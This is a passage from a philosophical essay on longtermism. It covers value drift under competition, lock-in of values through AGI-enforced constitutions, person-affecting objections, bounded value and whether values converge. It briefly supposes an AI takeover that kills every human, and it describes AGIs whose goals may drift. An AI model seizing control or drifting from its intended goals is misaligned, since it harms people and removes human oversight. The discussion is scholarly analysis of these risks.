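Bostrom also describes how some eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton at the start. In a war over resources, eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents would probably be on every side. If agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, some eudaemonic agents might strike a good deal with the eventual winners and be safe forever. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful, risky and indirect way to reach the same result, because the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton.

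*Beyond Existential Risk* is more optimistic. It doubts that evolutionary forces could make a single kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand those forces and be able to coordinate against them. This is a persuasive argument against inevitability, but a weaker reason to expect that people will succeed in restraining those forces, since people can understand a collective problem and still fail to solve it. Assadi gives the example of nuclear disarmament in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on futures that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

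Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- a world government that bans practices which are advantageous but unwanted
- coordination strong enough for separate powers to do the same by agreement
- a defensive advantage so strong that each community can ignore its competitors

If competition is certain to prevail when all three conditions fail, the probability that it prevails is at least the probability that they all fail. Assadi doesn't estimate this. If each condition had a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the probability would be at least 12.5%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be at least 0.8%. These figures are for unchosen futures, which may or may not be bad.

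Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory, even though early farmers were worse nourished and suffered more disease. Over thousands of years nearly all of humanity took up farming, and no one could have stopped this, because Stone Age people had no means of global coordination. The industrial revolution later transformed farming societies, but nobody planned it as a correction. If technology stops advancing, there may be no more such revolutions, and whatever is competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

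Competition may also change what people want before anyone can stop it. A later generation might gain full control of its future and use that control to pursue the values competition had left it with. Assadi suggests that AGI, which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can, might preserve complex values without loss. He also suggests that if an AGI's goals did drift, someone might be able to reset it to an earlier state. This would require a saved copy of that state, and whoever was in charge would have to want to restore it.

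All three of Assadi's conditions would stop selection without undoing its results. If a world government or an unbeatable defense stopped selection in year 500 of the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents would keep their 43% of resources but would not recover the other 57%. The arrangements that protected them from further losses would protect the fitness-maximizers too.

### Persistence skepticism and the reply from lock-in

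Some people doubt that anything short of extinction can have a lasting effect, a view MacAskill and Assadi call persistence skepticism in *Beyond Existential Risk*. On this view, the effects of dictatorships, world wars and changes in cultural values fade over time until they make no difference to what we should expect of the distant future. The earlier case of a civilization that relapses and recovers at the same rate shows how this could happen. After a few hundred centuries, its chance of being in the shortfall is about one half, whether it started there or not.

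A skeptic who rejects concern about drift can consistently support only what *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Max-PS, the rule of maximizing the chance that human-originating civilization survives, and not reducing existential risk in general. This rule gives no reason to prevent an AI takeover, even one that killed every human, because the AI would probably carry on a civilization that humans started. To object to the takeover, the skeptic has to judge that the AI's civilization would be worse than ours. Forethought argues that anyone who makes that judgment has no strong reason to refuse similar ones, such as whether the long-term future would be better if the United States or China became dominant.

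Replacement civilizations raise a similar problem for the skeptic. If someone else would probably settle this part of space anyway, preventing human extinction mostly changes who lives here. The skeptic could assume that every civilization is equally good in expectation. Extinction would still be bad, but its special status would then depend on the one-in-four chance that nobody else comes.

History appears to support the skeptic, because almost nothing has lasted. Forethought replies that past change need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in a slot. People have lost control of the future because they die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and have no institution that reliably carries out their wishes after their death. New technology could remove each of these limits.

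*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the best-developed mechanism, and both essays follow it. In Forethought's version, a dominant power wants to keep some constitution in force forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution. Copies in many places protect the AGI against destruction. As working versions learn and change, the power can reload the original to check that they still have the same goals, as if the Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

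Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before an event and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This definition is broader than one that requires a state civilization will almost certainly never leave. Society can keep changing after the event, as long as it follows a narrower range of paths.

Territory in space is the other main mechanism. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds it plausible that a group with advanced technology could defend a star system against a much richer attacker. Targets are hard to hit across light-years, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. If stars went to whoever reached them first, the groups with the most power when settlement begins would keep that power, while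 an auction would favor whoever was richest at the time. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. The division could therefore come soon after an explosion in AI capabilities.

Drift could become irreversible if fitness-maximizers expand into unclaimed space and can defend what they take, because later generations could not recover that space by deciding to live differently. But the same defensive advantage would protect eudaemonic agents who got there first.

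Other mechanisms involve copying or designing people. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their subjects to approve of them, and would then have no rebellion to fear and no need for surveillance. Even without a dictator, parents might give their children unshakable versions of the moral views of the day. If moral progress happens mainly because new generations think differently from old ones, this would remove one of the main ways of correcting moral mistakes.

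A regime does not need any of these tools when it takes power. It might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, and use those to secure another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 50% chance of falling in the first 10 years, a 25% chance in the next 20, a 12.5% chance in the next 40, and so on, halving at each stage. It has about a 29% chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 50% for every stage, the regime would almost certainly fall eventually. The constant 1% chance of correction in the earlier illustration is therefore a generous assumption, since the people who benefit from a shortfall may keep reducing that chance.

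MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. Forethought expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through something other than human extinction or AI takeover. These are judgments, and neither essay derives them from a model. They also cover every kind of lock-in, including that of good institutions, so we cannot infer from them how likely permanent drift is. Still, they count against the skeptic's confidence that extinction is the only lasting event.

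### How a lock-in might fail

The skeptic can answer that even an AGI-enforced constitution would have to survive new evidence, shifting concepts and chance.

Suppose the constitution protects "every conscious being". The AGI will meet kinds of mind its designers never imagined, and it may learn things about consciousness they did not know. If it ignores what it learns, it will apply the rule badly and may fail to foresee threats, but if it uses what it learns, its understanding of the rule can change, perhaps greatly over thousands of centuries. Reloading the original AGI is only a partial fix, because the original has to learn about the new world before it can judge a new case, and its concepts may shift as it learns. Designers could avoid some of this problem by choosing simple rules, such as a list of who owns which star, since complicated values seem more vulnerable to it.

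Chance matters because the periods are so long. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 centuries, an institution has to keep its risk of failure below about 1 in 14,000 per century. No human institution has come close to demonstrating such reliability. Independent copies can make random faults very unlikely to destroy the whole system, but they don't protect against a design flaw they all share.

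Distance might also break up a single dominant culture. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's post about his essay, accepts that an early lead in AGI and space could have a lasting impact, but doubts that one culture could stay dominant across many star systems, because without faster-than-light communication the settlements could not keep in touch often enough to avoid diverging. Distance is less of a problem for a lock-in that needs no contact. Each spacecraft could carry its own copy of the AGI and the constitution, and the defense of territory already depends on distance.

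Even where these arguments succeed, they show only that a lock-in may end. Settlements that drift apart at random may get worse as easily as better. Distance would also make a repair harder to organize. In a passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that if settlement begins before humanity has reflected together on its values, the resulting civilizations may be too far apart to coordinate on any moral priority. If the constitution that failed had been holding competition in check, its failure would start the drift again.

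### Permanence that nobody can observe

People living through a shortfall may be unable to tell whether it is permanent. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Humanity might rationally go on hoping until the end of its existence.

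Greaves uses the case to work out when an existential catastrophe happens. Intuitively, it happens when the dictatorship takes over, and anyone who later discovered the lock-in would only be learning of a catastrophe that had already occurred. But if a catastrophe is any event that sharply lowers the expected value of the future once we take for granted that the event occurs, then the discovery counts as one too, because it is such strong evidence of lock-in. Greaves avoids this result by asking what the discovery would cause, with the past held fixed. The discovery would not cause the regime to be permanent, so it is not the catastrophe.

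The distinction matters for the objection because people's hope of recovery reflects what they know, which may be very little. In Greaves's case somebody is hiding the truth, but drift can leave people ignorant without any concealment. Eudaemonic agents might lose their last chance to organize a successful reversal in an ordinary year, when they are richer than ever and no single event marks the loss.

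People who waited for a correction would learn only slowly whether one was possible. The civilization in the earlier illustration began with a 10% chance that correction was impossible and, if it was possible, a 1% chance of correction each century. After 100 centuries without a correction, its people should put the chance that correction is impossible at only about 23%. After 500 centuries they should put it at about 94%, but by then the shortfall would have lasted 50,000 years.

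## Whether unrealized potential is a loss to anyone

Even a permanent shortfall matters only if falling short is bad, and some philosophers doubt that it is. Civilization might settle permanently into a common-sense utopia when it could have filled a galaxy. Everyone in the utopia would be happy, and the trillions of people who might have lived around other stars would never exist to be unhappy. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and it is hard to say who that would be here.

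### The person-affecting objection

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. People who never exist lose nothing by it.
3. Different long-run trajectories contain different people.
4. Therefore a flourishing shortfall is no worse than a better future, unless it harms people who would exist either way.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, defends the second premise in reply to the common complaint that utilitarians must have as many happy children as they can. He says utilitarians want everyone to be as happy as possible, which means only that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. In his example, the king of Fervia promises his people that their general happiness will soon rise, because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. The average goes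 up, but no Fervian is any happier. A happy child can raise the average in the same way, but the child isn't happier than before, because the child didn't exist before. Narveson concludes that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without. He later put the idea in a slogan that Pummer (2016) quotes in order to reject in *Adding Happy People*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

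The third premise comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Any large policy changes who marries whom and when they conceive, and these effects spread. Parfit thinks it plausible that three centuries after a community chooses between two policies, nobody living there would have been born under the other one. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

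This premise is weakest when drift is fast. If each round of the earlier example lasted only a week, many of the original eudaemonic agents might live through the whole process. Their shrinking share of total wealth would not obviously harm them if they were still growing richer every week. But if competition drove them into poverty and killed them, the victims would be people who existed from the start.

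### The non-identity problem

The fact behind the third premise is also a reason to reject the first. In a case Parfit calls Depletion, a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many centuries than it would have been under conservation. The later people have lives worth living, and under conservation they would never have existed, so the choice is worse for nobody. Parfit finds it very implausible that there is no moral reason against choosing depletion. He calls the difficulty of explaining that reason the non-identity problem.

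In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) describes a woman, Clare, who is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills them at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. Yet conceiving now would not be worse for the child she would have, because that child would otherwise never exist.

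Some shortfalls closely resemble Depletion. Suppose one generation lets competition erode friendship and art, and its distant successors have poorer lives that are still worth living. None of those successors could have had a better life. Anyone who thinks Depletion makes things worse has rejected the first premise, so they can't use it to dismiss this shortfall.

Some defenders of the premise accept that Depletion does no harm. David Boonin, whom Parfit discusses at length, grants that choices like Depletion can make things go much worse but holds that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. His position does not help the objection, because a risk tally concerns how bad outcomes are, and Boonin agrees with Parfit about that. Other philosophers hold that bad effects matter less when they are worse for nobody, so they would count the shortfall but give it less weight.

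Depletion and Clare's choice are limited as evidence, though, because we can judge both by comparing equal numbers of people with better or worse lives. Parfit proposed in 1984 that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life. That principle doesn't cover cases in which the numbers differ, and a common-sense utopia falls short of a settled galaxy largely because it has fewer people. Someone could therefore believe that Clare should wait and still not consider it a loss that trillions more people never live.

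### Narrow views, wide views and the asymmetry

Under a narrow person-affecting view, we judge an outcome by whether it is worse for particular people. Under a wide view, we also compare how good it is for the people in it with how good the alternative would have been for the people who would have existed instead. Parfit came to favor a wide view, arguing that coming into existence with a good life benefits a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. On this view, by conceiving now, Clare benefits her child less than she could have benefited a different child conceived later.

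Parfit applies this reasoning to the end of history. Suppose that everyone chooses a treatment that lets people live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Nobody dies young, and the last generation lives very well. On a narrow view nothing has gone wrong, but on Parfit's wide view the choice is likely to be very much worse than continuing to have children, because humanity's survival would have benefited a great many future people. For the same reason, a shortfall is a loss whether it means that fewer people exist or that people are worse off than they could have been.

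The asymmetry is the idea that miserable lives count against an outcome but happy lives do not count for it. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) explains its appeal in terms of victims: a person we create with a bad life has a complaint against us, but nobody has a complaint if we decline to create someone who would have been happy. Narveson reached a similar result from the logic of duties. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child break the duty to prevent suffering, because the child suffers, but parents who have no child break no duty to promote happiness, because there is nobody whose happiness they have failed to promote. Frick (2014) also defends the asymmetry in the doctoral dissertation *‘Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People’*.

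Parfit thought the asymmetry between harms and benefits could not be true. If harms and benefits always involve a comparison with some alternative, then a man who comes into existence and suffers for fifty years has not been harmed, because never existing would not have been better for him. If harms can be bad in themselves, Parfit saw no reason why benefits could not be good in themselves. He allowed that we might have stronger reasons to avoid harming people than to benefit them, but only as a matter of degree. Pummer thinks no defense of the asymmetry has succeeded. He believes we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

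The appeal to victims avoids part of Parfit's argument because it doesn't need a theory of benefits. But while a victim's complaint can make an act wrong, the absence of victims is a weaker reason to think that an empty universe is as good as a happy one, which is the comparison we need to rank outcomes.

### Three outcomes compared

Suppose eight billion people are alive and the rest of each person's life is worth 1 unit. Thomas says there might be 10^16 future people, or vastly more, so let the best future contain 10^16 successors whose lives are also worth 1 unit each. The third outcome below has 10^14 successors whose lives are worth −1 unit each. The last column takes the narrow view and adds a penalty for miserable lives.

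| Outcome | Total view | Narrow person-affecting view | Narrow view with the asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills everyone now alive | 0 (second) | 0 (last) | 0 (second) |
| Present people live well, and their successors realize 5% of the best value | about 500 trillion (first) | 8 billion (joint first) | 8 billion (first) |
| Present people live well, and their successors suffer | about −100 trillion (last) | 8 billion (joint first) | about −100 trillion (last) |

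The total view and the asymmetry produce the same order, but they differ enormously on the gap between the first two rows. They also differ on what lies above the second row. Raising the successors from 5% to 100% of the best value would add 9.5 quadrillion units on the total view and nothing on either person-affecting view, so if the objection is sound, a pleasant shortfall is no loss.

But the objection also removes nearly all of the longtermist case against extinction. On the total view, living people's losses make up only about one part in 62,500 of the difference between the first two rows. If only those losses count, the harm of extinction is the death of eight billion people. That would still be the worst disaster in history, but it would no longer be categorically worse than other disasters.

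Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the last 1% of deaths could prevent nearly all of civilized history. If we count only the deaths of eight billion living people, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 7.92 billion deaths, which is 99 times the difference of 80 million between the two wars.

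Someone who uses the person-affecting objection to exclude shortfalls from a risk estimate cannot consistently cite trillions of lost future lives to rank extinction first. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) accepts a similar consequence on the basis of contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that the pain, deaths and psychological trauma of existing people can count as reasons against extinction, but that the loss of civilization and the absence of people who would never be born cannot.

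The third row is harder to accept. On the narrow view, a drift into suffering is no worse than the 5% future and better than extinction, because the people who suffer would not otherwise have existed. The asymmetry avoids this result but risks another. In one of Thomas's cases, we can leave Adam alone with a good life or add Eve, Cain and Abel. Eve and Cain would be as happy as Adam, and Abel's life would be slightly bad. If only complaints matter, we should add nobody, because only Abel would have one. Any large future will contain some people like Abel. If the 5% future had 500 trillion successors, and more than one in 62,500 of them had a life as bad as those in the third row, the asymmetry would rank that future below extinction too.

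Thomas does not find that conclusion compelling. He suggests that the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel but never require it. On this view, the future with a few Abels is permissible, and the future full of suffering is still a disaster. He also thinks a great many person-affecting views support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

These views could therefore reverse the usual ranking. Greaves points out that people who don't regard early extinction as enormously bad may still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. They would need a benchmark other than extinction for how bad such a catastrophe must be. The two endpoints of Bostrom's drift would also differ in how bad they are. An economy with no conscious beings contains nobody who suffers, so on the asymmetry the only loss is what living agents lose along the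 way. But a world of joyless laborers makes the future worse if their lives are worse than nothing.

### Fewer lives or poorer lives

Wide views need not follow Parfit in treating every missing happy life as a loss. Thomas sketches a wide theory that keeps the asymmetry. It compares outcomes two at a time, adding the effect on people who exist in both to the difference in well-being between equal numbers of people who exist only in one outcome or only in the other. If one outcome has extra people, the theory also counts their well-being, but only if their lives would be bad.

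Two futures could each realize 5% of the best value on the total view, one with 10^16 successors whose lives are worth 0.05 units each, and the other with 5 × 10^14 successors whose lives are worth a full unit each. Present people do equally well in both. On Thomas's theory, the first future is 9.5 quadrillion units worse than the best future, as it is on the total view, but the second is no worse than the best future.

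On this theory, extinction is 8 billion units worse than the best future, because only the people now alive would lose anything. Measured against the best future, drift that leaves everyone with a poor life is therefore more than a million times as great a loss as extinction. But in a direct choice between the two, the theory favors drift, because present people would survive. Thomas calls this kind of inconsistency the thorniest problem for the asymmetry, because pairwise choices may no longer give a single ranking. It also undermines the SF model's scale, which needs one fixed distance from extinction to the best future and a place on it for every other outcome.

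The person-affecting objection is therefore most persuasive against counting shortfalls in the number of people. It is much less persuasive against counting drift that makes lives worse, since anyone moved by Depletion or Clare's choice already has a reason to care about such drift.

### Bounded value

A critic who wants to keep extinction near the top of the tally and leave out pleasant shortfalls would do better to argue that value has a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the formula for a bounded version of the total view:

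V(o) = f(Σᵢ vᵢ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is person i's well-being in outcome o, with zero for anyone who does not exist in it. The function f increases with total well-being but never exceeds an upper limit. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1. If we choose units so that a common-sense utopia contains 2 units of well-being, its value is tanh(2), or about 96% of the maximum. A galaxy with a billion times as much well-being could add only the remaining 4%, while extinction, with a value of zero, would lose the entire maximum.

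MacAskill and Assadi describe an intuition that supports a ceiling on how good a future can be. According to this intuition, no future is so good that we should give up a guaranteed utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also avoids the conclusion that we should make any sacrifice, however large, for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

On the view that value is bounded, some drift would be nearly harmless. By year 1,000 of the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents' share of all resources has fallen to 0.6%, which in a galaxy is still hundreds of millions of stars. If one happy solar system is enough to bring value near its ceiling, those agents could realize almost all possible value, provided that the fitness-maximizers who own the rest create nothing bad.

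However, the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving futures to come close to it, and high enough that the world is not close to it already. If past and present people had already supplied the 2 units, extinction today would prevent at most the last 4%.

MacAskill and Assadi next reply that bounded views violate separability, the principle that what we ought to do should not depend on parts of the universe we cannot affect. The sum inside f includes everyone who ever lives, so the right choice today could depend on how happy people were in ancient societies or on whether distant aliens flourish, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd. They add that if the universe already contains a vast amount of well-being, we can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. A galaxy would then be roughly a billion times better than the utopia,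 even on a bounded view.

This last step works for f(W) = W/(W + 1), which becomes straighter as the background grows, but not for tanh at the scale I have just set. With tanh, the utopia would deliver about 98% of whatever the galaxy could add, however large the background was. A defender can therefore keep the pleasant shortfall small by choosing a suitable function, but will still have to explain why aliens matter to the choice.

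The more damaging reply concerns suffering. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense infernotopia", in which the solar system's resources all support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. We could let this happen or use a risky technology that would probably make the hell ten times larger but might painlessly end civilization before the hell began. They think it at least fairly plausible that we should use the technology only if the chance of making things worse is small enough to offset a tenfold increase in badness. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

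A view that limits how good the future can be, but not how bad, no longer supports a focus on extinction. Bad futures could range in value from slightly below zero to almost unimaginably far below it, and making one less bad could matter more than anything else. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so if one happy solar system nearly exhausts the possible good, the worst outcome is more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best is above it. Even a chance of about one in 10^22 that someone would fill the reachable universe with suffering could then make human survival bad in expectation. Parfit had already called a related view structurally flawed for capping the positive value of quantity but not the negative value.

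The defender could add a floor, a limit on how bad an outcome can be. This would block the calculation, but it would imply that once a hell is large enough, making it ten times larger hardly matters. Without a floor, tiny chances of enormous harm would dominate every decision even though tiny chances of enormous good could not, so the view would also lose one of its attractions. Bounded value is therefore a reasonable ground for leaving the common-sense utopia out of a tally, but not for leaving out drift into suffering.

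### Reasons that do not depend on extra happy lives

People who reject the total view often still think extinction would be terrible. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of good lives still to come. Others, including Frick, whom Mogensen cites, think humanity itself is valuable and that we should conserve it as we conserve other valuable things.

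Parfit also thought that his judgment about the two wars could appeal to people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness. They might care most about science, art and progress toward a just world, and expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. This reason also applies to shortfalls, since a civilization that survived for a billion years without art or science would lose those achievements just as an extinct one would. Knutsson, following the philosopher Christopher Meacham, uses a similar concern to defend the asymmetry. Our aversion to extinction may be a reaction to the loss of cultures, traditions and knowledge, so it does not show that adding happy people is good.

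The best-known account of this kind is Samuel Scheffler's. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after our own deaths. His "afterlife conjecture" is that much of what we value rests on the assumption that humanity will outlast us. He draws on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Nobody has to die early, but people lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature (summarized in a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019). If the conjecture is right, the approach of extinction would harm living people in a way not captured by counting deaths, and that harm could count even on a narrow person-affecting view.

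Foreseeing drift might have a similar effect on some people. A composer who learned that nobody would care about music in three hundred years might find composing less worthwhile. But this harm requires people to foresee the drift, and slow drift may go unnoticed. This is also a conjecture about how people would react to a situation nobody has faced.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, offers reasons that do not depend on such a reaction. He argues that our existing attachments give us reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity to want the chain of generations to continue. He also thinks we have a conservative disposition to preserve what we value. In a review of the book, Greaves explains that Scheffler finds the broadly utilitarian account misleading because it makes concern for future generations look like purely a matter of moral duty.

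Scheffler wants human life to continue under conditions conducive to flourishing, so his reasons also apply to drift that destroys those conditions. Someone who values friendship has a reason to want it to last, and a future in which competition had eliminated friendship would frustrate that wish even if the population were enormous. The handout describes people who take part in traditions as "custodians" of values, and they can fail in that role even if humanity survives.

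These reasons are much harder to extend to potential that nobody has ever realized. A common-sense utopia might preserve everything we now love and still fall short of a settled galaxy, but we have no attachment to societies that never existed. Scheffler's account thus gives us a reason to fear the erosion of what we have, and much less reason to regret that the future is not a billion times larger. The reasons also do not grow in proportion to the number of people who might live, so they cannot restore the ratios that the SF model produces.

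In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) doubts that the afterlife conjecture supports conservatism as closely as Scheffler supposes. It is also unclear whose attachments count. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, based on the attachments and projects of its last few generations. After values had drifted for a long time, the people alive would have different attachments, and by Scheffler's reasoning they should preserve the values that had replaced ours. We can have good reason to prevent that future without showing that it is worse from an impartial point of view.

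## Whether values will converge without help

A shortfall that almost never happens adds little to a risk estimate, however bad it would be. Beckstead (2013), in *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument*, asked whether advanced civilizations could settle into many different lasting states or would all end up near the best one if they survived long enough. In an emailed reply published with the post, Bostrom mentioned the idea that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". If so, large shortfalls are improbable and survival is nearly all that matters. But he also allowed in the same email that a civilization's values and ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

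*Beyond Existential Risk* compares convergence to gravity. A planet pulls in objects that come close enough, and the rest escape. Similarly, any civilization good enough to realize 1% of the possible value might be drawn onward until it realizes 90%.

The objection needs a lot of confidence in this pull. Suppose that a civilization that converges on good values realizes 95% of the best feasible value, and one that doesn't realizes 5%. With Surviving at 80%, the SF model gives these results:

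| Chance of convergence, given survival | Flourishing | Value of a 1% cut in the Flourishing gap, relative to a 1% cut in the Survival gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 83% | 80% | 1 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.2 |

Someone who thought values had a 50% chance of converging without help would still consider the Flourishing gap four times as important as the Survival gap. Even someone certain of convergence would consider the Survival gap more important only by a factor of about five.

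Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) divides the hope that values will converge without help into three conditions. Most people with power would have to converge, they would have to converge on the correct view of what makes the future good, and that view would have to motivate them. A narrow target can still be reached if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers found some because they were looking. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to 5–10%.

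### Moral truth that people might discover

Moral realists believe that some things are right or good regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, people might discover moral truths as they discover mathematical ones. Many moral disputes today stem from disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle such factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years.

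On this view, even a global dictator would probably work out what was valuable and then pursue it. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts believed this. An immortal dictator is a useful test because he has no competitors to limit him. If moral truth is enough to bring about a good future, it should be enough in his case.

But the dictator might learn the truth and not care. Philosophers called externalists think this is possible because they see no necessary link between judging something wrong and being averse to it. Many people who believe they ought to give more to charity still don't. Internalists think a sincere moral judgment always carries some motivation. If they are right, a dictator who likes his present aims has a reason to avoid moral arguments. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that he could irrevocably commit his resources to those aims before hearing anything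 that might change his mind.

This reply shows that convergence could fail under either theory, but not that it usually would. The dictator can avoid an argument only if he suspects where it leads, and he may have absorbed it before he had any power to protect. Neither theory can be used to predict how many people would shut out such arguments, because that is a question about psychology.

Under moral realism, moral facts don't depend on us, so they may also be very different from anything we now want. Forethought gives the example of buying a partner a birthday present. After countless years of ethical reflection, you might conclude that your partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would return the present because of what they might conclude after that much reflection. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of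 thought may also fail to persuade them in an afternoon, which Forethought compares to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

### Wealth and selfish wants

Convergence might not require people to become much more moral. Most people care at least slightly about doing good, and their selfish wants may be easier to satisfy than their moral ones. As they grow richer, they could run out of worthwhile things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on moral ends.

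Economists describe such preferences with a quasilinear utility function:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral ends. Each extra dollar of x adds less utility than the one before, while each extra dollar of y adds the same amount, or nearly the same amount. Suppose the person's utility is U = ln(x) + y/1,000,000. The next dollar of x adds 1/x, and the next dollar of y always adds one millionth. This person spends their first $1 million on themselves and every dollar after that on moral ends.

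| Money to spend | Spent on oneself | Share spent on moral ends |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 99% |
| $1 trillion | $1 million | 99.9999% |

Someone with a weaker conscience would still start giving, but only once they were richer. If moral spending added a thousandth as much, the person would keep the first $1 billion, but a trillionaire would still give away 99.9%. Forethought expects the people who decide how to use the cosmos to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are, so the argument seems to hold even if they are barely altruistic.

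It works only if every other want is satiable. Suppose the same person also likes shrines to their own image, and each dollar spent on shrines adds 1/900,000, with no diminishing returns. They would spend $900,000 on ordinary comforts, everything beyond that on shrines, and nothing on moral ends however rich they became, even though they care about moral ends nine-tenths as much as shrines. At great wealth, extra money goes to the want whose returns diminish most slowly, and if two wants have no diminishing returns, it all goes to the one the person values more, even if the difference is slight.

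Someone with such wants might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or try to collect as many galaxies as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that wants can also be satiable for each person but not for everyone together. A person who wants to be the richest alive will stop once they are, but if many people want this, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. Moral spending may also be misguided. For example, a believer could use the resources of many stars to build temples and regard this as altruism.

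The giving of today's billionaires is weak evidence against values converging without help. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some may plan to give much more when they die, but billionaires are already far too rich for another dollar to improve their daily lives.

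Selfishness might also produce good results by itself. Hardly anyone set out to enrich the whole world, but trade for personal gain has done so. Forethought doubts that this extends to everything of value. People have little selfish reason to create happy lives that do not benefit them, and may have a selfish reason to create digital servants whose lives go badly.

### People who want to do whatever is right

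Alice may want to help the poor and believe that doing so is best, but she would continue even if she learned that something else was better. Or she may want to do whatever is best, and help the poor only because she thinks that helping them is best. In the second case, philosophers say she is motivated by the good *de dicto*, meaning under the description "good".

People with the second kind of motive have a reason to pool their evidence. Suppose Alice thinks only pleasure matters, Ben thinks knowledge matters too, and each regards the other as a careful judge of the question. Their disagreement should make each of them less certain. With enough discussion they might come to agree, and both would then act on the answer because they want to do whatever is best.

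If Alice instead wants what she would favor after reflection, and Ben wants what he would favor, they are answering different questions. Alice can learn about Ben's values from his conclusion, but not necessarily about her own. They could agree on every fact about a world of blissful minds that know nothing, including what those minds feel, and still rank that world differently.

Forethought doubts that many people are like Alice in the second case. People rarely act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn. They want more of what they already like, including power. Many would also limit their reflection so that they could never question a religion or the priority of biological humans, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook.

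### Reflection from different starting points

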